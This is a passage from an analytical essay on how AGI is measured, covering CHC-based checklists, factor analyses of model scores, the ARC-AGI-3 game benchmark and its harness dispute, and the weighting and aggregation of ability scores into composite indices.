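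CHC theory instead places mathematical knowledge beside the other broad abilities rather than downstream of one of them. If the chain is right, a model might do badly on a mathematics test partly because it has trouble following instructions. But Jin and colleagues inferred the chain's direction from existing models, because retraining many models to test it would cost too much.

The structure may also be changing as companies build new kinds of models. On four tests, Krakauer found that the largest factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. The later period includes the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer sees signs of specialization but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

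### The dispute over CHC theory

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about what a general factor means in people. Spearman thought it reflected a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. Another theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help each other develop. In both alternatives, the general factor is a useful summary of a mind but doesn't cause anything in it.

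Krakauer applies the same distinction to machines. The general factor is closer to a real mechanism if models' scores correlate because the models share an architecture and a training objective, and closer to a mere statistical pattern if the cause is shared training text or steady improvement over time. The studies so far can't fully separate these explanations.

Critics of CHC theory say that it explains little, makes no testable predictions and is too closely tied to the Woodcock-Johnson test. School psychologists have also found serious problems with diagnosing children from their pattern of strengths and weaknesses across CHC abilities. This warning is relevant to checklists because people could easily read an AI model's cognitive profile the same way.

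The main counterargument is that the pattern in the data is very regular. Krakauer summarizes evidence that general factors from test sets built independently by different teams correlate above 0.95 with each other. The general factor also predicts people's education, job performance and health. This evidence strongly supports a general factor, but it gives weaker support to the broad abilities, the part of the theory that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

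Supporters of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model can argue that a good classification of abilities helps people choose tests, even if it doesn't explain how the mind works. That seems a reasonable defense of using CHC as a source of checklist items. Supporters can also cite Carroll's 460 datasets as evidence for the broad abilities, but those datasets cover only people, so they can't show that a language model's abilities divide in the same way.

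### Rating the questions instead of the models

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much of each ability a question demands, then measure how much of that demand a model can meet. This method does not depend on comparing models with each other. The team includes Kyllonen and Hernández-Orallo, and it developed its scales from Hernández-Orallo's 14 abilities. It has no scale for working memory or processing speed, which it considers uninformative about machines, although Hendrycks and colleagues list both.

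The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above." Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each level has three sample questions. A separate number records how hard the answer is to guess.
2. GPT-4o rates every question on every scale. A false-belief story, for instance, might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. The team collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way. On a sample of them, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with ratings that five people had agreed on.
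3. A model answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot how the success rate falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.
4. The researchers compare abilities with demands. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is too high for it. For more accurate predictions, they train a small program for each model, which learns from the model's past answers how the demands combine.

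The team tested these prediction programs on 15 language models. They scored each program by the chance that it would give a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The programs averaged 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

For comparison, the team trained a language model to predict success from the full text of each question. This model also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but only 0.79 on new ones, and its performance dropped sharply on new benchmarks. The demand ratings evidently generalize better to unfamiliar material. Their predicted probabilities are also well calibrated, with an average error of about two percentage points on new tasks and four on new benchmarks.

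Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure probably comes from the score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which measures ranking, not the percentage of correct predictions. The score for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks was 0.85.

An advantage of the method over factor analysis is that a model's ability score stays the same when other models join the study. Factor analysis results can change with the sample, and Zhou and colleagues cite the different factors in the 2023 and 2024 studies as an example. But accurate predictions do not show that a machine has 18 separate abilities. The team found that six of its ratings predicted success about as well as the full set. Some scales also overlap heavily, although the team attributes part of the overlap to its choice of benchmarks.

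The test questions are also too easy for the leading systems of late 2026. The most capable model in the study was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and the team already had too few very hard questions to find the limits of the best models it tested. The scales have no upper end, so researchers can add harder questions without changing the meaning of the existing levels.

The levels do not yet show how a model compares with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes to fix this by estimating what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly and converting that share to a logarithmic scale. If each level meant a tenfold drop, for example, a question that one person in ten could answer would be at level 1, and one that one in a hundred could answer would be at level 2. Most tests have results only from particular groups, such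 as students, so a language model has to estimate how everyone else would do, and the levels can be no more accurate than those estimates.

### Duplicate items and poor indicators

A checklist can count the same thing more than once if its items correlate too closely. Ilić and Gignac used separate tests for ethics and law, for health, and for miscellaneous facts, and these correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. A model's score on one test therefore predicts its scores on the other two, but a checklist with an entry for each would give points for all three. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds a single factor and likewise concludes that many benchmarks measure the same construct.

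Double counting can also happen within a single test. Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of their other scales. Using those questions to score the logic item on a checklist would therefore also measure knowledge and reading.

Two checklist items should not be merged just because they correlate. Almost any two skills will correlate in a sample where the newer models are better at everything, but a new kind of model can improve much more at one than the other. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models made their clearest gains in areas such as logic and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds, though this last result comes from only about 300 questions. A single entry for knowledge and reasoning would have hidden the difference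 between the two.

The opposite problem is an item that indicates a wider skill in people but not in machines. Anybody who can solve college-level mathematics problems can almost certainly do basic arithmetic, but Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve such problems and still struggle with arithmetic. Krakauer's results also suggest that mathematical skills are less closely linked in machines than in people. After he removed the trend over time, scores on grade-school word problems correlated more closely with programming scores, at 0.90, than with competition mathematics scores. He had only 19 models, so the exact order of the correlations could easily change.

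However strong the general factor is, factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share, because if every model scores zero on an ability, there are no differences to correlate. A person who, like GPT-5, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories would have severe amnesia, and an examiner couldn't tell from the mathematics score. Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Krakauer didn't test long-term memory storage, so their results can't justify leaving it off a checklist.

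## Turning a skill into a test with a pass mark

Only a direct test can reveal a weakness that all models share. Whoever designs the test has to decide which tasks to use, how to keep them secret, which people to compare the models with, what score counts as a pass, and how much to trust the result.

### A fixed protocol or an open description

Burnell and colleagues want testers to make these decisions in advance. In their protocol, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a sample of people, and then rank the system against those people. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The set should include tasks that people find easy, because machines fail some of them. The questions should be private, and an outside party should audit them and the results. People must get the same instructions, examples, answer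 format and tools as the system.

Burnell and colleagues also want every score to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. The tasks may be badly worded or too much alike, or they may measure something other than the intended faculty. A model's answers can also vary widely when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. Their highest standard is the 99th percentile of the human sample rather than its best member, partly because it is hard to estimate the margin of error on a maximum.

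Hendrycks and colleagues let whoever tests a model against their checklist choose the questions. They usually treat passing a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the skill. In their sample planning question, the model must plan a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik using only the available direct flights. A grader who suspects that a model has memorized the answer can invent another trip in a few minutes.

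The drawback is that two graders may ask different questions and give the same model different marks. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. That works well enough for a clear failure, such as GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. It works less well for a partial mark, such as GPT-5's 2 points out of 4 for induction, because another grader could easily have given 1 or 3.

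### A test made of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 shows how a tester can turn one skill into a scored test. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation set up by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It tests whether a system can learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it. A system plays a game it has never seen, without instructions or a stated goal. It has to explore, infer the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan its moves.

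Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. A game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go." Players need only basic ideas, for instance that objects persist and can bounce off each other. After the tutorial, random moves should almost never win a level.

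This test does not isolate one ability by the standard of Burnell and colleagues, because a low score could come from poor exploration, reasoning or planning. ARC Prize partly makes up for this by recording every game along with the model's reasoning. Its staff studied 160 replays from the spring of 2026 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but failed to turn the observation into a useful rule. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 saw by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout.

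One of the replays shows how a system can pass for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game in 37 moves while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. It would have passed a test that stopped there, but it failed the second level, where the real rule mattered.

### Keeping the games unseen

ARC Prize designed the new test after contamination problems in two earlier ones. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), the test taker works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to another grid. The official test puzzles were private, but they resembled the public ones, so a company could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions. Most of the private puzzles would then be familiar to the model.

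ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a puzzle presented as rows of numbers. The model treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the color code ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark's name. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

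In ARC-AGI-3, only 25 of the 135 games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public games should help less with them. ARC Prize uses 55 of them to test commercial models and keeps 55 for a competition. It never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves. The 55 games used to test commercial models could still leak, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers to run the tests.

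Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend rewording the questions, or asking similar ones, and seeing whether the score drops. This requires no secrecy and catches a model that has memorized answers. It would probably not catch the training that ARC Prize describes, since a model that has practiced on millions of similar puzzles should handle a reworded one too.

### Testing people

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, with a limit of 30 minutes. A typical successful attempt took about eight minutes. The testers told participants which actions were available, as they did with the models, and never mentioned AI.

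About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games this way and kept 135. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games is therefore true by design, and does not mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for each public game. Across all of them, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest public game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest, and the private games are harder still.

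The sample falls short of what Burnell and colleagues ask for. It included only people who could get to San Francisco for the session, and ARC Prize did not try to make it representative of the wider population. ARC Prize also excluded people who rushed through the games, whose results might have lowered the human average.

People and models also took the test under somewhat different conditions. People saw colored pictures, while the models received the grids as text. People could remember what they had just been thinking, but in the official setup a model could do this only through the notes in its replies.

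### Setting the pass mark

ARC Prize grades efficiency as well as success. For each level, it divides the median number of moves among people who finished by the system's number of moves, then squares the result. If the human median is 10 moves, a system that needs 10 earns 100%, one that needs 20 earns 25%, and one that needs 100 earns 1%. Squaring penalizes extra moves more heavily than a simple ratio, which would give the system that needs 20 moves 50%. ARC Prize gives some extra credit for beating the human median, but caps it so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the score.

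Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the sixth, for a total of 21. A system that matches people on the first four levels and then gets stuck earns 10/21, or 48%. A system that finishes all six but always takes twice as many moves as people earns 25%. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a system can eventually figure a game out, so it helps to look at the completed levels too.

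To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because finishing the level after that point would earn at most 4% for that level. But a stopped system also misses the later levels, which carry most of the weight, so the effect could be larger for a system that starts slowly and then improves.

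The pass mark is 100%, which means a system matches human efficiency on average across all the private games. ARC Prize originally compared systems with the second-best player on each level, but found that one lucky choice could set an unfair standard. It switched to the median player among those who finished, which raised scores by about half a percentage point.

Even the new standard is much higher than ordinary performance, because the median leaves out everyone who gave up. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A system that scored 48% would match the average tester but appear to be less than halfway to human level. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the estimate fits the 42% completion rate.

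### From under 1% to 100%

No leading model reached 1% when the test came out. In a six-level game, a model that matches people on the tutorial alone scores almost 5%, so the models must usually have failed the tutorial or taken far more moves than people. The table combines the launch results with later ones from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*. All the scores are for private games.

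| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.4% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | Standard |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
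| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 72.4% | Not listed |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | Not listed |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | Not listed |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.1% | Not listed |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | Provider adapter |

The harness for the last result comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness also changed slightly during the year. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt with an explicit invitation for models to carry notes from one move to the next. Retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so ARC Prize did not update their scores. The spring results may therefore be slightly lower than they would be with the new prompt.

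Smaller models still score far lower on the games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 2.6% in November. Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, although Inkling had nearly matched it on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with 81.7% against 83.9%. Either the games require something the puzzles do not, or ARC Prize tested the two models with different harnesses.

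ARC Prize gives these scores to two decimal places, without margins of error. If the 55 games are a random sample of all the games that ARC Prize might have made, the standard error of a 62.7% score, its typical distance from the true average, is at most about 7 points. That is small compared with the rise from under 1%. But the difference between 97.7% and 99.1% means very little. GPT-6 Astra had six results with the same harness, one for each reasoning level, and 99.9% was the best of them.

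### Why one model earned two marks

The standard harness gives a model the game and any notes it wrote in its earlier replies. The provider adapter uses two general features of OpenAI's programming interface. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarizes older parts of a long conversation.

Bigio and Sanders had shown in July why these features mattered. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play when it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 40 pictures at once. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

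GPT-6 Astra gained even more, scoring between 96.7% and 99.9% across all reasoning settings with the adapter, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. It scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none." A model that does no hidden reasoning has little to retain, so compaction probably accounts for part of the improvement. The best run with the adapter also cost less than the best run with the standard harness, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

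News reports often compared scores from different conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol had played the easier public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

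ARC Prize had good reasons to be wary of helpful harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with the official setup and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let the model write programs to search its own history. On another game, it scored 0% with both. The first result shows that the model could read the text grids well enough to play. The two results suggest that a specially built harness includes some of its designers' problem solving, which may not transfer to other games.

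The provider adapter uses features that OpenAI did not design for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted general settings available to every customer but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings. ARC Prize now publishes both marks. It uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

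TNW objects that the 99.9% result came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model, but it adds that any developer can use the same features. The adapter seems the fairer choice for a comparison with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

### The failed prediction about efficiency

ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people. Even a system that could finish a game might need many more moves than a person to learn the rules. But with the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize now thinks that performance is closer to all-or-nothing, and that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

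However, ARC Prize counts only the actions that affect the game, not the system's thinking. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. The test therefore shows that Astra learned from less experience than people needed, but not that it learned more cheaply.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call it AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The foundation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. The foundation also maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which Astra did not fully do.

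The foundation's own competition supports its caution. Faisal reports that the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such entries as purpose-built and run under strict limits on computing power. Contestants play a separate set of private games, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those of commercial models. Still, if a specialized program can score this well, a high score is weak evidence of general ability unless the system is also known to be general.

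ARC Prize tries to exclude commercial models that companies have trained specially for the games, but it can't inspect their training. Its post on Astra does not discuss whether OpenAI used lookalike games in training. Such training would not make the moves any less efficient, but it would make the games more familiar, and the test depends on their being unfamiliar.

### Workarounds and the person with a notebook

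Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a wider kind of assistance they call "capability contortions," in which strengths hide a weakness. Their main example is a long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once. A programmer can paste in an entire codebase and the model will answer questions as if it had learned the code, though it may retain nothing for the next conversation. Search tools can also hide a weakness by making up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for real abilities will misjudge how close AGI is.

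Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. A score for the bare model would also be a poor guide to how the finished product performs. They note that the human brain, too, consists of specialized parts that work together. But they admit that their approach has an awkward result, since it is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They say testers should at least give people the same tools.

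Suppose Anna can't form lasting memories but writes everything down in a notebook she always carries. Ben has an ordinary memory and no notebook. On Monday a friend tells each of them an address, and on Friday the friend asks for it. Both answer correctly.

If the notebook counts as part of Anna, Burnell and colleagues would give her the mark. If it counts as an outside tool, they would want Ben to have one too. Hendrycks and colleagues would fail her on memory storage, because the address was never in her memory. An examiner who gave Anna full marks for memory would make bad predictions about her, even if failing her seems harsh to a friend who only wants the address. If the friend mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a restaurant on Friday, Ben may think of the allergy at once, but Anna has to know that there is something to look up. Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar item,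 which requires a system to apply a user's preferences over time without a reminder. Anna's notebooks may also become harder to search as they accumulate over the years.

Much of the case against workarounds therefore concerns what a system achieves. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. A test of the whole system could detect both problems if it recorded computing use, ran for long enough and included questions that nobody had prepared for. If Anna still matched Ben on every such test, the objection would mostly fail, though she might still lose the notebook. Separate tests would still help someone who wanted to treat her, because they would show that her mistakes came from memory rather than carelessness.

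GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it is like Anna because it keeps only the thoughts it wrote down after each move. It scored 99.9% with the adapter, where it is more like Ben, although compaction resembles a notebook because it replaces old experience with a summary. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss 99.9% as the product of a workaround and treat 62.7% as the model's true ability.

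The equal-tools rule is harder to satisfy in ARC Prize's third setup, which let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers couldn't run programs and didn't have even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. None of the three setups tests the kind of memory that Anna lacks, because each player gets only one attempt at a game and nobody tests what the player remembers a week later.

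## Weighting the items and adding them up

Once every item has a mark, someone has to decide how much each mark counts and how to combine the marks. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up to get an "AGI Score" from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI by their definition. Their totals of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 would change with different weights, a different division of the abilities or a different kind of average.

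### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of their ten broad abilities 10 points, then divide those points among 47 smaller items.

| Ability | Items and their points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
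| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combining senses 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or layout 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
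| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgment 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten kinds of speed, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **100** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, account for 10 of those points, and reasoning for another 7. Some improvements are counted under unexpected skills. For example, GPT-5 can handle much longer documents than GPT-4, but Hendrycks and colleagues credit this under reading rather than working memory, where both models got full marks for text.

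These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025. As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed no others, so the leading systems of late 2026 have no official AGI Score. Anyone may grade a newer model, but an unofficial score might not be comparable with the published ones.

### The same marks under other rules

Even with equal weights, the total depends on what counts as one ability. People learn general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics at school, and the project's website has a heading called "Acquired Knowledge." If these three counted as one ability among eight, they would make up an eighth of the total instead of three tenths. GPT-5 averages 97% on them and 40% on the other seven, so its total would fall to 47%.

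Leaving out speed, which depends partly on hardware, raises GPT-5's total to 60%, because the model scored only 3 of the 10 points for speed.

A list maker could also give equal weight to the 47 items instead of the ten abilities. Speed would then make up more than a fifth of the total, because it has ten items, while memory retrieval has only two.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal abilities (as published) | 27% | 57% |
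| Nine equal abilities, without speed | 27% | 60% |
| 47 equal items | 27% | 54% |
| Eight equal abilities, with the three school subjects merged | 19% | 47% |
| Weakest ability only | 0% | 0% |

Some conclusions don't depend on the rule. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no reasonable rule could rank it below GPT-4. A system with full marks on everything would score 100% under all of these rules. The choice of rule matters for claims about how close a system is to AGI. For example, GPT-5 was more than halfway there under three of the five rules.

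### How far strengths can offset weaknesses

An ordinary average lets a strength in one ability fully make up for a weakness in another. The generalized mean is a family of averages that limits this. For *n* scores, it is

M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power *p*, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. With *p* = 0.5 it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. At *p* = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of all *n* scores. As *p* falls further, the result gets closer to the lowest score.

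Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities and another scores 90 and 10. Every version of the formula gives the balanced system 50, but the uneven system's combined score depends on the exponent. The last column shows how much a small improvement in the uneven system's weak ability raises its combined score, compared with an equal improvement in its strong one.

| Exponent *p* | Name | Result for 90 and 10 | Relative value of improving the weak ability |
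|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 40 | 3 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30 | 9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18 | 81 |
| Toward −∞ | Minimum | 10 | Only the weak ability counts |

The choice of exponent therefore determines how much a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. When *p* is 0 or below, a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, however high the other scores are.

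### The coherence score

Because no single exponent is obviously right, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes averaging the results for all exponents from −1 to 1. Fourati stops at −1 because lower exponents bring the result closer to the minimum, which is a poor measure of progress because it changes only when the weakest ability improves. This "coherence" score is 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati used an earlier AGI Score of 58% for GPT-5, and the same calculation with the current marks gives about 23%.

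GPT-5's zero for storing memories should make its result zero for every exponent from −1 to 0. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which raises GPT-5's geometric mean from zero to about 16%. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the coherence score about 36%. The checklist awards whole points, each worth 10% of an ability, so no grader could tell whether a model's memory deserved a millionth or a hundredth of full marks.

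Small improvements from zero also have large effects. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. Its AGI Score would rise by only 3 points, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. That jump might be right if most of what people do depends on lasting memory. But this dependence is an assumption of the formula, which would produce the same jump if the zero were for hearing.

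Fourati offers some evidence from other tests. GPT-5 scored about 10% or 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to its coherence score of 24% than to its AGI Score. GPT-4 scored 6% on a difficult set of language tasks, close to its coherence score of 7%. This evidence is weak because these percentages depend on how hard the tests are, and the ordinary average would have been a better match for results on an easier test.

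Applying the same method within each ability gives even lower scores. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adaptation, the card-sorting item. A weighted geometric mean reduces its reasoning score from 70% to 19%, mostly because of the lost card-sorting point. Fourati concludes that 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. A more natural conclusion is that strict averages are unsuitable for narrow items, since many capable people would fail at least one of the 47.

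### Arguments about the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Equal weights are also easy to understand and hard to manipulate, since a company can't argue for extra points in whatever its model does best. But they give the same penalty to very different failures. A deaf person and a person with severe amnesia would each lose about 10 points, although a deaf person can do almost any kind of intellectual work and a person with severe amnesia can't. Equal weights can also count closely correlated abilities more than once. Some of the weights within abilities are odd too, such as planning being worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

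Weights could instead reflect economic use. This would suit OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, and would give employers and governments a more practical number. But people who favor economic weights disagree about how to set them. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields and many tasks already don't justify the price of a leading model. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

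Economic weights are also difficult to apply to mental abilities. Nobody pays for working memory by itself, and almost every job requires it along with other skills. The weights would also change with wages and prices, so a model's score could rise or fall even if its abilities stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions of AGI for a more basic reason. They argue that a narrow technology can make a lot of money, as the iPhone has earned billions of dollars without being intelligent. For the same reason, they reject a standard that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which AGI would be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

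Hendrycks and colleagues give some support to a weakest-link rule by comparing a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but they add up the scores, which lets high scores make up for low ones. Fourati argues that this is inconsistent, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory. The DeepMind team led by Burnell uses something like a weakest-link rule when it describes a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties on the team's list.

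This rule hides nearly all progress. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, zero, although GPT-5 is much better at mathematics, reasoning and speech. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics also show that a system can score zero in one ability and still do well in others. The rule would also give a deaf person zero. Fourati's version applies only to "essential" faculties, which avoids this absurd result if hearing isn't essential, but somebody then has to decide which faculties are essential.

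The last option is to publish no total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total could mislead. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none for storing long-term memories would score 90%, but a kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing the cognitive profile along with the total. Fourati also thinks that no single number can represent intelligence, and would report the ordinary average beside the stricter ones.

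A profile is the best guide to what a system can do, but readers can't always use it to tell which of two systems is ahead. They can with GPT-4 and GPT-5, because GPT-5 is at least as good on every item. When each system is better at something, a reader who wants a ranking has to weight the items, and may do so without noticing. A total also makes it easier to follow progress over time, and forecasters have already predicted when a system will score 95%. It seems reasonable to publish a total as long as the profile and the weights appear beside it, so that readers can recalculate it.

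### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one estimate of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index has no list of abilities and no weights set by hand. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the first version used nearly 40 benchmarks and compares the method to item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate a person's ability and the difficulty of test questions together.

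In the ECI, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

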